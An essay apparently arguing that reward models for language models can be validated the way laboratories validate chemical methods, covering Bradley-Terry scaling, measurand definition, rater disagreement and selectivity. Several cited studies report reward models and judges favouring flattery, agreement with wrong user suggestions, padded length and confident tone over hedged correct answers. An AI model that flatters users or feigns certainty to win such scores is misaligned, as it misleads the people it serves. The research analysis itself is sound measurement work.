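# Validating reward models as laboratories validate measuring instruments

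## Reward models, and how a laboratory validates a method

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score for the quality of the response. Developers of AI systems, especially large language models, build reward models because they want qualities, such as helpfulness, that nobody knows how to write as a formula, and because people cannot grade the millions of answers that a model produces in training. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the reward model as a proxy, because the designer often has only a description of the goal and must turn it into a statistical model before training can begin.

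If a proxy is wrong, a system trained on it learns the wrong thing. Laboratories face a similar problem when they measure arsenic in fish or cholesterol in blood. They address it through method validation, which uses tests to show that a defined procedure is adequate for a stated use before anyone relies on its results. There appears to be no equivalent standard for reward models, though the laboratory documents already contain much of what one would include.

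### Scores and what developers do with them

The best-known use of a reward model is in reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. The AI model being trained, known as the policy, writes a response. The reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Best-of-n selection avoids the computation of training by leaving the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to the same prompt, perhaps 16, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Developers also use reward models to filter large collections of texts, keeping those that score above a threshold, either to assemble training data or to stop poor outputs before a user sees them.

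These uses depend on different properties of the score. Best-of-n selection depends only on how the score ranks answers to the same prompt, and mainly on which answer ranks first. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. A filter with a single threshold applies the same cutoff to responses to different prompts, so a score of 2 has to mean roughly the same thing for a recipe as for a legal summary.

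Many reward models learn from comparisons. A person reads two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, and the developer collects many thousands of such choices. To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things by paired comparison. Each response has a reward r, and the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is the logistic function of the margin, the reward of A minus the reward of B:

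P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a margin of 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. Negative margins mirror these, so −1 gives 27%. During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible by minimising a penalty, −ln P, over the labelled pairs. If the rater chose A and the model's margin for A over B is 2, the penalty is 0.13. If the margin is −2, the penalty is 2.13 and the correction to the model is larger.

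Under the formula, each additional unit of margin multiplies the odds of preference by about 2.7, so the scale has a definite unit. Its zero is arbitrary, because adding 10 to the reward of every response to a prompt changes none of the probabilities. A filter that applies one threshold across prompts therefore depends on where zero falls for each prompt, which comparisons within prompts don't determine. The formula also assumes that one number per response is enough. If most raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, no set of rewards can reproduce their choices.

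A reward model that learns from preference data in this way and outputs one number is called a scalar reward model. The main alternative is a judge, a language model prompted to score or compare responses in words. A judge needs no preference data of its own and can follow written criteria, but its verdict may change with the wording of the instructions and, if its text is sampled at random, from one call to the next. A scalar reward model has neither weakness in the same form. Much of the 2026 evidence on measurement quality concerns judges, so it is less certain to apply to scalar models. Developers also use language models to produce the preference labels that scalar models learn from, as Yu and colleagues describe, so a judge's mistakes can enter a scalar model.

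### What exactly a laboratory validates

*Harmonized guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2002), issued by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), describes how a single laboratory should establish that a method is good enough. Under these guidelines, a validation applies only to a defined protocol, a specified analyte (the substance to be measured), a range of concentrations, a type of test material and a purpose. Combined, their examples describe measuring total arsenic in seafood, between 0 and 50 parts per million, to screen food, with a standard uncertainty below a tenth of the result. The procedure has stated tolerances, such as heating at 100 ± 5 °C for 30 ± 5 minutes. If the laboratory uses the procedure on a material outside the defined class, the validation no longer holds, and the results carry an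 extra error of unknown size.

A statement of the same kind for a reward model might name one saved version of the model, with its prompt template and serving software. It might specify that the model will score the factual correctness of answers of 50 to 800 words to English-language medical questions, in order to choose the best of eight. It might also require that a panel of physicians rank the chosen answer first or second in at least 85% of cases. The figures are invented, but every item in the statement matters. If the questions were legal instead of medical, or the model were used for reinforcement learning instead of best-of-eight selection, the evidence would no longer cover the case.

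Thompson and colleagues want the laboratory to write all of this down, including the pass criteria, before any testing starts. This is still recommended practice. Eurachem, a European network of analytical chemists, publishes a handbook for working laboratories, *The Fitness for Purpose of Analytical Methods* (third edition, 2025). In a supplement on planning, it advises laboratories to decide beforehand on the materials, the number of repeats, the order of the experiments, the statistical analysis and a target value for each performance characteristic. In the physicians' example, a team that set the pass mark at 80% after measuring 81% would not have tested the reward model, because it would have chosen the mark knowing that the model passed.

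Validation also tests the assumptions behind a method. A chemist who reads concentrations off a straight line assumes that the response is proportional to concentration, that there is no significant bias and that the scatter is the same along the whole line. The Bradley-Terry model has its own assumptions, including the single scale. Thompson and colleagues allow light precautionary checks where laboratories have long and successful experience with a technique, but where experience is slight they ask for strong evidence, and generally for a detailed study of the full range of circumstances. Reward models for text are in the second group, because researchers proposed them in roughly their present form only in 2018, and developers replace the models, and the policies they score, every few months.

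### Neighbouring ideas

Calibration establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known reference values, so that users can convert between them. It is usually one part of a validated method, and a well-calibrated instrument can still be too imprecise for a given decision. The word has a narrower sense in machine learning, where a reward model is calibrated if raters prefer the higher-scoring response in about 73% of pairs with a margin of 1, and if the rates at other margins also match the model's predictions.

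A laboratory that adopts a method already validated in a trial across several laboratories has only the smaller task of verification, which means showing that it can reach the published performance. A team that downloads a public reward model and reproduces its published benchmark result has done something similar. It knows that its copy works as described, but not yet whether the model suits the team's own prompts. Thompson and colleagues treat validation as something a laboratory does once, or at long intervals, to predict performance, while quality control is continuous monitoring of that performance. For a reward model, quality control could be as simple as scoring the same 200 responses every week and looking for drift.

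Error is also different from uncertainty. The error of a result is a single number, the difference between the result and a reference value. It is unknown for an ordinary sample, which has no reference value. Uncertainty describes how wide a range of values the evidence leaves open. A result can have a small error by luck and still be very uncertain.

Measurement errors can be random or systematic, and the two kinds need different remedies. In an invented example, an expert panel grades an answer at 6.0 out of 10. One judge scores the answer five times and gives 7.1, 7.0, 7.2, 6.9 and 7.0. Its mean is 7.04 and its standard deviation is 0.11, so it is precise but has a bias of about +1.0. A second judge gives 4.5, 7.5, 6.2, 5.4 and 6.4, with a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.1. Averaging reduces the second judge's random error. If its scores vary independently, the mean of 100 of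 them has a standard deviation of about 0.11. The first judge's mean will still be about one point too high, however many scores are averaged. Chemists say that a method with small bias has good trueness, which they can establish only by testing the method on something whose value they already know.

The *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM) gives official definitions for most of these words. Its companion, the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), explains how to evaluate and combine uncertainties. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), made up of eight international organisations, maintains both. The GUM is being revised in parts. ISO/IEC (2024) adopted a new introductory part, and the 2008 main text received an amendment on nonlinear models in 2026.

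OIML's *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (2012) reproduces the vocabulary's third edition with minor corrections. A draft of the fourth edition, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)*, was open for ballot from 21 April to 14 July 2026. On 2 November 2026, JCGM's publications page still offered only the third edition, so the older definitions remained current.

The delay is partly due to a dispute over the word "uncertainty". The existing definition is numerical and concerns the spread of values one could attribute to the measurand (the quantity one intends to measure). According to the minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026), its working groups had discussed replacing this definition with "doubt about the value of the measurand that remains after making a measurement". About 450 people voted on the change at a webinar in July 2025. Two-thirds favoured it, half wanted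 more justification, and the drafters kept the old wording. The numerical definition is more useful for reward models, because a developer can compare a number with a margin.

### Five places where error gets in

Thompson and colleagues sort measurement errors by the level at which they arise. The guidelines cover only chemistry, so the last column below is an analogy.

| Source of error | In a chemical laboratory | Likely counterpart for a reward model |
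|---|---|---|
| Repeatability | Scatter among repeated analyses within one run | Scatter when the same model scores the same response again under the same settings: random sampling in a judge, numerical rounding in a scalar model |
| Run effect | Day-to-day changes of analyst, reagent batch, calibration or room temperature | Changes between scoring sessions: new serving software, different hardware, an update to a judge that another company hosts |
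| Laboratory effect | Differences between laboratories in calibration standards, equipment and reading of the protocol | Differences between teams that follow one recipe: their raters, random seeds and prompt templates |
| Method bias | Error common to all laboratories that use the method | Error common to all reward models of one kind, such as higher scores for longer answers whatever their content |
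| Matrix variation, or sample-type effect | Bias that differs between materials within the defined class | Bias that differs between kinds of prompt or response, for example code and medical advice |

An experiment at one level cannot detect errors at the levels above it. Scoring a response a thousand times with one reward model measures repeatability very well, but it doesn't show what score a second model, built by another team from the same recipe, would give. Thompson and colleagues report that in chemistry the first three effects are generally of similar size, so ignoring any of them makes the stated uncertainty too small. They add that a laboratory working alone is in particular danger of overlooking its own bias, which is usually the largest contribution. Most developers of reward models are in the same position. There is no reason to expect the proportions to carry over from chemistry,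 and a scalar model with almost perfect repeatability could easily have large errors at the higher levels.

In 2002, matrix variation was the effect that chemists recognised least. Under the guidelines, a laboratory measures it by analysing a representative collection of materials in a single run, estimating the bias for each, and calculating the variance of those biases. The same calculation works for a reward model if experts have graded responses of several types. Suppose a reward model scores medical advice 0.9 points too high and code 0.2 too high, but poems 0.6 too low and translations 0.5 too low. The average bias is zero, so a report that gave only the average would make the model look excellent. But the standard deviation of the four biases is 0.7 points, and a comparison between a medical answer and a poem would be off by 1.5 points.

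Estimating bias requires a reference value, so chemists measure certified reference materials, which are samples whose composition is known with a stated uncertainty, and compare their mean result with the certified value. The nearest equivalent for a reward model is a set of responses graded by experts. This is a much weaker reference, because experts often disagree about the quality they are grading.

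### Reward models as instruments

Researchers have already described reward models as measuring devices, although few developers treat them that way. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models do the same job as evaluation metrics, the programs that researchers have long used to grade machine translations and summaries. Both judge the quality of generated text, and both should agree with human raters. Researchers who develop metrics usually test them before using them, as chemists do with a new method. For example, they introduced the translation metric BLEURT in 2020, tested it in an annual competition for metrics, and only then tried it as a reward.

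Gehrmann complains that researchers in the two fields hardly read each other's work. He examined up to 300 papers per field for each year from 2021 to 2025, with about 10,000 citations per field and year, and found that citations from one field to the other made up less than 10% of the total. Nearly 40% of the citations in reward-model papers went to other reward-model papers. The method is crude because it assigns a cited paper to a field by words such as "metric" or "policy" in the title or abstract, but the gap is wide and stable over the years.

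He backs the argument with two small experiments. In the first, he ran CometKiwi, a 2022 translation metric with 550 million parameters, on the harder translation questions of a benchmark for reward models. It picked the better translation from English into Chinese 86% of the time, against 80% for GPT-4o, a far larger general model. It scored 68% on translation into German, one point below the best judge. It did badly on translation into English, scoring 59% from Chinese against 77% for GPT-4o. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion than the paper's title might suggest. A specialised instrument can beat a general one inside its range, and that range has to be found by testing.

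In the second experiment, Gehrmann gave several language models the instructions that human annotators had received and asked whether each summary was attributable to its source article. A metric trained for the task had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, while the prompted models' correlations were between 0.42 and 0.50. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other on 89% of the cases, although human raters agreed with each other on only 73%. Gehrmann infers that the models attend to similar features of the text. In laboratory terms this looks like method bias, which is a reason not to treat agreement between two judges as evidence that either is right. He concedes that flaws in the human labels could explain part of the gap, and stronger models have since replaced both judges.

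In 2025, Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues, whom Gehrmann cites, asked whether judges are valid and reliable, the two standards social scientists apply to questionnaires. They suspect that the rapid adoption of judges was premature. Among metrologists, the JCGM working group responsible for the GUM held a workshop on AI in November 2025. The group came away wanting terminology that both the metrology and AI communities recognise, and more attention to uncertainty in classification by AI.

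Gehrmann does not think the two fields should merge, and some of his reasons also limit the laboratory analogy. A metric usually has one narrow, standardised target, while a reward model has to cover many tasks and often encodes one company's rules on, say, which requests to refuse. Two reward models may therefore disagree without either being faulty. Reward models are also targets of optimisation. Training changes a model to raise its reward score, whereas the arsenic in a fish does not change in response to the assay.

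The usual check on a reward model is its accuracy on labelled pairs, which is the share of pairs in which it scores the response people preferred above the other. Gehrmann points out that public benchmarks such as RewardBench 2 report accuracy of this general kind but not the calibration of the scores. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher and ignores the margin between the two scores. For example, two reward models could each get 75 of 100 pairs right, the first with a margin of 3 on the pairs it gets right and 0.3 on those it gets wrong, and the second with a margin of 0.3 on the pairs it gets right and 3 on those it gets wrong. On average, the first would score the better response 2.2 points above the worse one, while the second would score it 0.5 points below. Training a policy for high average reward on such pairs with the second model would push it towards the worse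 responses.

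## What quantity a reward model measures

Trueness and precision describe the measurement of some particular quantity, so a laboratory has to name that quantity, the measurand, before it can test either. The simplest argument for validating reward models as chemists validate methods has two premises:

1. Validation needs a measurand.
2. A reward model has a measurand.
3. Developers can therefore validate a reward model.

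Laboratory practice supports premise 1. Thompson and colleagues want the analyte specified down to its chemical form, such as "total arsenic" rather than just "arsenic". Most of the arsenic in seafood is in organic compounds that are far less toxic than inorganic arsenic, so a flawless measurement of the total could still mislead someone who wanted to know whether a meal was safe. Step 3 needs slightly more than the premises supply, because a developer must also be able to find the measurand's value on test cases. But the main difficulty is premise 2, because developers variously describe reward models as measuring quality, helpfulness or human preference, which are different quantities.

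### What the comparisons determine

The zero of the reward scale is arbitrary, and it can differ from prompt to prompt. Write r(x, A) for the reward of response A to prompt x. Suppose that a second reward model gives r′(x, A) = r(x, A) + c(x), where c is any function of the prompt alone. Its margin between responses A and B is

r′(x, A) − r′(x, B) = r(x, A) + c(x) − r(x, B) − c(x) = r(x, A) − r(x, B)

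Because their margins are identical, the two models predict the same choice for every pair and have the same training loss, no matter how many comparisons a developer collects between responses to the same prompt.

In an invented example, a reward model scores two recipes 3 and 1, and two legal summaries 0.5 and −1.5. A second model gives the recipes the same scores but adds 4 to both summaries, making them 4.5 and 2.5. Both models predict that raters will prefer the higher-scoring response in each pair 88% of the time. A filter that keeps everything above 2 would keep one recipe with the first model's scores, and the same recipe plus both summaries with the second's. The preference data give no reason to favour either filter.

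This rules out ranking responses to different prompts by raw score, comparing average rewards on different sets of prompts, and treating a low score as a sign that a prompt got a poor answer. Best-of-n selection is unaffected because it only compares responses to the same prompt. Comparing two policies on the same prompts is also safe, because c(x) adds the same amount to both averages.

Statisticians have long known that comparisons put a fixed set of items on one scale if a chain of wins leads from any item to any other. The items' Bradley-Terry scores are then unique up to a single constant, as *ResponseRank* (2025) explains. Preference data for language models usually don't meet this condition, because raters compare only responses to the same prompt. If raters have compared poems only with poems and code only with code, the data don't support a comparison between a poem and a program.

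A trained network will output numbers for both anyway. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) points out that statistical results on how well deep networks perform in regression don't apply directly to Bradley-Terry reward models, in which a single network scores both responses and the two scores determine the probability that one is preferred. The network's offsets between prompts may be partly sensible, since a model that has learned to mark down factual errors in one subject may well do so in others. But that depends on how the network generalises, which the developer would have to test separately, for instance by asking raters to compare responses to different prompts. The developer could also score one reference response per prompt and report every other score as a difference from it. This gives each prompt a known zero, though the zeros match across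 prompts only if the reference responses are equally good.

### Ranks or distances

Even within a prompt, it is unclear whether a reward model's scores form an ordinal or an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, only the order counts, so ranks and medians are valid, but differences and averages have no fixed meaning. On an interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, equal differences represent equal amounts, so averages are meaningful, but ratios are not, because the zero is arbitrary.

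An ordinal scale is enough for best-of-n selection but not for reinforcement learning, which raises the average reward. Suppose three responses to a prompt score 0, 1 and 5. A policy that gives the worst and best responses equally often averages 2.5, while a policy that always gives the middle response averages 1. If the scores were 0, 1 and 1.5, the order would be the same, but the first policy would average 0.75, less than the second.

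If the Bradley-Terry model is correct, rewards within a prompt form an interval scale with a meaningful unit. This can be partly tested. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives the exact condition for a set of rewards to reproduce the choice probabilities, which is that the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. Suppose raters choose A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. Each preference implies a reward margin of 1, so the margin between A and C should be 2, and raters should choose A over C 88% of the time. If the figure is only 73%, no rewards can fit all three percentages, even though the majority choices all fit the order A, B, C. A developer could run this check on a few hundred triples of responses.

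The size of large margins also depends on the choice of curve. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley-Terry as a special case of a wider family of models and shows that Bradley-Terry holds only under particular assumptions about how judgements of quality are distributed. The older Thurstone-Mosteller model uses the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Under that model, two steps of 73% combine to 89% instead of 88%, a difference too small to detect in most datasets. Two steps of 95% combine to 99.95% instead of 99.7%, so the expected rate of upsets falls from about 1 in 360 to 1 in 2,000. It seems safest to treat rewards as roughly interval for small margins and as ordinal for large ones, until a test shows otherwise.

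### Three candidates

The narrowest candidate for the measurand is the share of the actual annotator pool, working under its instructions and time limits, that would pick response A over response B. Held-out labels from the same pool supply reference values directly. But the annotators are seldom the people whose preferences the developer cares about.

A broader candidate is what a specified population would choose, such as licensed physicians or the adult users of a product. The broadest is how good the response is, regardless of who is asked. Suppose 70% of the annotators prefer a fluent answer that gives the wrong dose of a drug to a clumsier correct one, while only 10% of physicians do. A reward model that gives the fluent answer a margin of +0.85 correctly measures the annotators' preference. The margin should be −2.2 for the physicians, and +0.85 has the wrong sign as a measure of quality.

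A population measurand also needs a rule for combining the preferences of people who disagree. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* which rule Bradley-Terry training applies by default. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's income. A response's Borda count is the average probability that it beats the alternatives. They proved that, with unlimited comparisons of randomly chosen pairs, training ranks responses by Borda count, but the proof does not cover the size of the rewards.

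Their example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of users lose 1 unit of benefit from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 units. The average effect is a gain of 3.2 units, but 80% of comparisons go against mentioning the grant, so the trained margin is −1.4. More data would not help, because the comparisons record which response each person preferred but not by how much. The researchers proved that no method can always recover even the order of average benefits from such comparisons. If a developer has only preference data, the measurand can therefore be a population's average rate of choosing a response, but not the population's average benefit.

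Quality itself is easiest to define when it can be checked without raters, as when a program is run against tests. Helpfulness in general has no such check. Social scientists have the same problem with intelligence and democracy, and respond by collecting several kinds of evidence. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), by Khaoula Chehbouni and colleagues, applies their criteria to LLM judges. The criteria include whether the scores cover all relevant aspects of the concept, correlate with other measurements of it, and predict outcomes that should depend on it. Good results on all three would justify some confidence, though less than a chemist gets from a certified reference value.

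### Disagreement and definitional uncertainty

A steel rod has no single length to a hundredth of a millimetre unless a temperature is specified. A one-metre rod is about a tenth of a millimetre longer at 25 °C than at 15 °C. Metrologists call this definitional uncertainty. According to the vocabulary that OIML reproduces, it comes from the finite detail in the definition of the measurand (the quantity being measured) and is the practical lower limit on the uncertainty of any measurement, so a better ruler cannot reduce it.

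Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether their short story is any good, and raters compare a blunt response with a tactful one. Half the raters want bluntness and choose the blunt response 90% of the time, while the other half want tact and choose the blunt response 10% of the time. The blunt response gets 50% of all choices, so the trained margin between the two responses is 0. The margin would also be 0 if every rater were indifferent.

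How much definitional uncertainty there is depends on the measurand:

- For what these annotators would choose, there is almost none. The answer is 50%, and extra labels will pin it down more closely.
- For what a population would choose, the definition is incomplete until it fixes the mix of people. If 70% want bluntness, the blunt response wins 66% of the time and the margin is +0.66. If 30% do, the margin is −0.66.
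- For which response is better for this user, the margin is about +2.2 or −2.2, depending on something the prompt doesn't mention. More labels cannot narrow this gap, but one more sentence in the prompt could close it.

Siththaranjan and colleagues measured an effect of this kind on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which raters labelled half the comparisons for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. They trained reward models that output a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, and calculated how much of the variation in score the prompt and response explained. The share was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined. The shares were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41 with another form of distribution, so the drop on the combined data is more informative than the levels. The method also counts careless labelling as hidden context,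 so it cannot separate carelessness from honest disagreement.

Mixing judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness affected which responses the reward model preferred. The researchers tested this with prompts that people had used to try to trick chatbots into harmful answers, pairing a safe response with a harmful one. An ordinary reward model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful response in 52% of cases, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness preferred it in 25%. Training only on harmlessness reduced this to 4%, but that model was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. These were 2023 models, and the researchers had created the conflict by merging two sets of instructions. Such conflicts are harder to find in ordinary data because they aren't labeled.

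Disagreement also undermines the tests developers use to choose a judge. Usually several people rate each item, and the developer takes the majority rating as correct and chooses the judge that agrees with it most often. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied what happens when more than one rating is reasonable. In the final version, they tested nine judges on 11 rating tasks. Judges chosen the usual way performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen by allowing for several reasonable ratings.

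An earlier version shows how this can happen. Five commercial models judged whether online comments were toxic. The human data merged "not toxic" with "hard to say", so the researchers tested different assumptions about what share of the raters who gave that merged answer would also have accepted "toxic". With the share at zero, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the human decision to allow or suppress a comment 61% of the time, and Mistral Small 6%. With the share at 30%, Claude Sonnet 3.5 still ranked higher on agreement with the majority, but it matched only 55% of decisions, while Mistral Small matched 84%. The researchers cannot determine the true share from the ratings, so they cannot use them to tell which judge is better. Using newer models would not solve this problem, because it comes from the labels.

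Preference data have the same weakness wherever raters must pick A or B. A rater who would accept either the blunt or the tactful response leaves the same record as a rater who strongly prefers the one they picked. Adding a "both are reasonable" option remedies this. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, one rating per item with that option was as good for selecting judges as three without it.

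### Accurate labels for the wrong quantity

Labels can also be accurate and undisputed but stand for the wrong quantity. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (Tal, 2023) describes a neural network from the 1990s that accurately predicted which pneumonia patients would die, to help doctors decide whom to admit. A simpler program trained on the same records learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Doctors knew that asthma is dangerous in pneumonia patients, so they often sent those who had it straight to intensive care, where more of them survived. The records were correct, but the doctors wanted to know who would be at risk if everyone received the same care, which no record of actual deaths contains.

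Tal calls the mismatch "target specification bias", a systematic difference between the quantity that accurate labels represent and the quantity that decision makers have in mind. It is separate from label error, and more records from the same hospital would not expose it. Metrologists meet the same gap whenever they realise a definition in a physical device. The definition of the second refers to a caesium atom free of all disturbance, which no laboratory has. Atomic clock operators therefore vary the density of the atoms, use theory to estimate the frequency at zero density, and include the estimate's uncertainty in the clock's uncertainty.

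For a reward model, the label is often a hurried rater's choice, while the target is the choice the same rater would make after checking the facts. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* analyses this case. A rater who attends only partly to the content falls back on defaults, such as a preference for familiar formats or concise answers, and these become part of the fitted reward. In an invented example, the better answer should lead by a margin of 1, but the rater's limited attention halves that margin and a default worth 0.8 favours the other answer. The margin becomes −0.3, and the better answer wins only 43% of the time. The paper also shows that, without further restrictions, comparisons cannot separate reward, attention and defaults. A developer would need a method like the clock-makers', perhaps giving raters 1, 5 and 20 minutes on the same pairs and checking whether their choices settle.

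### Could the measurand be whatever the procedure yields?

Empirical methods in chemistry seem to avoid all these difficulties. Thompson and colleagues define an empirical method as one in which the quantity is the result of following the stated procedure. For example, the fat in a biscuit might be defined as whatever a named solvent extracts in a set time. Method bias is then zero by convention, and differences between types of material no longer count as errors. A developer could likewise define a reward model's measurand as the score that its recipe produces, which would make premise 2 true by definition.

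A team that scores the same prompts every week to see whether its policy has changed needs only a consistent procedure. But another team that follows the same procedure may still get different scores because of laboratory bias. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) proposes training several models in different ways that the protocol allows and checking whether they agree on the same cases. If they disagree systematically, the protocol has not defined a single quantity.

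The paper's demonstration used two models that inferred air temperature from different sets of chemical sensors. They had similar error, calibration and resistance to noise, yet the gap between their readings changed systematically with the temperature. Changing the sensors is a bigger change than retraining a reward model with a new random seed, so the result doesn't show how large the problem is for reward models. Žliobaitė also acknowledges that agreement between models doesn't show that they measure anything useful. A developer could avoid disagreement by defining the measurand as the output of one saved model, but then the score could never be wrong, and validation could test only whether the program runs consistently.

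The convention fails when someone uses the score as a stand-in for quality. Suppose a developer trains a medical chatbot on the reward model that preferred the wrong dose by 0.85. As an empirical method, the reward model made no error, since 0.85 is what the procedure gives. But the developer trained on the score in the belief that higher-scoring answers are better, and the procedure does not define quality. Relative to quality, the score's bias can be large and can differ between medicine and poetry, so the error that the convention set aside as irrelevant matters again.

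Premise 2 is therefore true only of a reward model whose developer has defined the quantity it is meant to measure. A workable definition might be the log odds that a licensed physician, with 20 minutes and a drug reference, would choose response A over response B to the same prompt. This definition specifies who judges and under what conditions, and it compares only responses to the same prompt. The developer can also obtain reference values for it by paying physicians to judge a sample of pairs under those conditions.

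## Systematic error: what else the score responds to

After defining the measurand, a developer checks the scores for trueness, meaning whether they are consistently higher or lower than the measurand. The developer has to find both the size of this bias and the property of the answers that causes it. If a reward model scores some medical answers 0.8 too high, the property that raised their scores will raise the scores of other answers too.

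### Selectivity

Selectivity is how accurately a method can measure the analyte when the sample contains interferents, meaning anything else the method responds to. For example, a colour test for ammonia is likely to respond to some amines, which are chemically similar. For a reward model, the likely interferents are properties that often accompany quality in the training data, such as length, a confident tone, agreement with the user or a familiar style. If good answers are usually longer than bad ones, a network that partly rewards length will still predict most of the raters' choices.

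Thompson and colleagues give a simple measure, the selectivity index:

selectivity index = (slope of the response to the analyte) / (slope of the response to the interferent)

Suppose that each extra grade of quality, as judged by experts, adds 0.6 to the reward, and each doubling of length adds 0.2 when quality stays the same. The index is 3, but an 800-word answer would still score 0.2 higher than a 50-word answer that is one grade better, because the four doublings in length add 0.8.

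The index also depends on the units. If the developer measured length in tenfold steps instead of doublings, the same reward model would have an index of 0.9. A more useful figure is the largest effect the interferent can have over the range in which the developer will use the model, which here is 0.8, or 1.3 grades.

To find the slope for length, the developer has to change length without changing quality. A correlation between length and reward isn't enough, because longer answers may contain more information. Chemists add the interferent to a blank, a sample that contains none of the analyte, and see how much the reading rises. When they can't test every possible interferent, Thompson and colleagues recommend testing the likely worst cases.

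### Length, doubt and agreement

Mathematics problems make good test samples because an answer can be padded and remain just as correct. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, a set of school problems. For each problem they prepared a correct answer (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one just as often when the correct answer is padded.

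All five reward models in the study failed this test. The oldest, built on the small network DeBERTa, did no better than chance on answers of ordinary length but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded, so it was mostly responding to length. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to pick the incorrect answer when the correct one was padded. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for long answers, and seem to have overcorrected.

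The reward models also penalised expressions of doubt. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. When both answers were wrong, all five models favoured the one without the hedge. Training on such scores would encourage a chatbot to sound certain whether or not it was right.

To test for flattery in the narrow sense of agreeing with the user, Fein and colleagues kept only questions on which a reward model already ranked the correct answer first, then added a suggestion from the user. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models favored agreement in 24% to 63% of cases. The DeBERTa model favored agreement with 63% of wrong suggestions and 60% of right ones, so its preference barely depended on whether the suggestion was right. A much better model from AllenAI favored agreement with 99.6% of right suggestions,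 but also with 58% of wrong ones.

### Comparing reward models with people

Most text has no answer key, so people have to supply the reference. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used a language model to rewrite answers so that they were longer, vaguer, more flattering, fuller of jargon or set out as lists. Because rewriting can also change other things, such as grammar, they had the model rewrite each altered answer again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Side effects of rewriting should appear in both and largely cancel. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

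Four reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those that tested jargon or vagueness. They disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists, because people liked lists too. The models' preference for lists may have come from their training data, in which raters chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two had one.

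The results on flattery show why a developer should look at more than averages. The reward models chose the flattering answer slightly less often than people did, but they disagreed with the majority of people on 40.6% of the pairs. Their errors went in both directions, so subtracting a fixed amount for flattery would not remove them. The three commercial judges in the study had a more ordinary bias toward flattery, choosing the flattering answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, against about 50% for people.

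### Familiar writing and inherited values

In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024) list 12 biases of judges. They test most of these by changing something that should not matter and checking whether the verdict changes. For example, they add an invented book citation to the worse of two answers. Self-preference, a judge's tendency to favour its own answers, is harder to isolate, because a strong judge may write better answers.

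Scalar reward models can favour text that resembles the output of particular language models, even though they don't write answers themselves. Fein and colleagues took 4,800 responses and calculated how much more probable each one was under one language model than under nine others. These figures correlated with the rewards at only about 0.1 on average, though each reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in size, some positive and some negative, with individual language models. This is weaker evidence than the length experiment because the researchers did not hold quality fixed. If one language model writes better answers than the rest, a perfect reward model would also favour text that resembles its output.

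A controlled experiment gives clearer evidence that a reward model's origins affect its scores. Developers usually build a reward model by retraining an existing language model, called the base model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined 10 leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had the models score every possible one-token answer to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word, and to 53 variations of that prompt. On the positively worded prompts, Gemma-based models gave higher ranks to words about relationships, such as "love", and Llama-based models to words about individual achievement and freedom.

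These models differed in their training data as well as their base, so the researchers trained their own pairs of reward models, one on each base, with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preferences, the gap narrowed during the first third of training and then stopped closing. Mitigating it took roughly 100,000 preferences, and even that many did not close the gap between models built on a third base, Qwen, and models built on the other two.

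The experiment doesn't show which reward model is biased, because nobody can say whether "love" or "freedom" is the right answer. But two instruments that are supposed to measure the same raters' preferences disagree systematically, so at least one must be measuring them incorrectly. Preference data probably contain few comparisons of this kind, which leaves the scores to depend on the base model. One-word answers are an extreme case, and the effect on ordinary paragraphs could be smaller.

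### What a correction leaves behind

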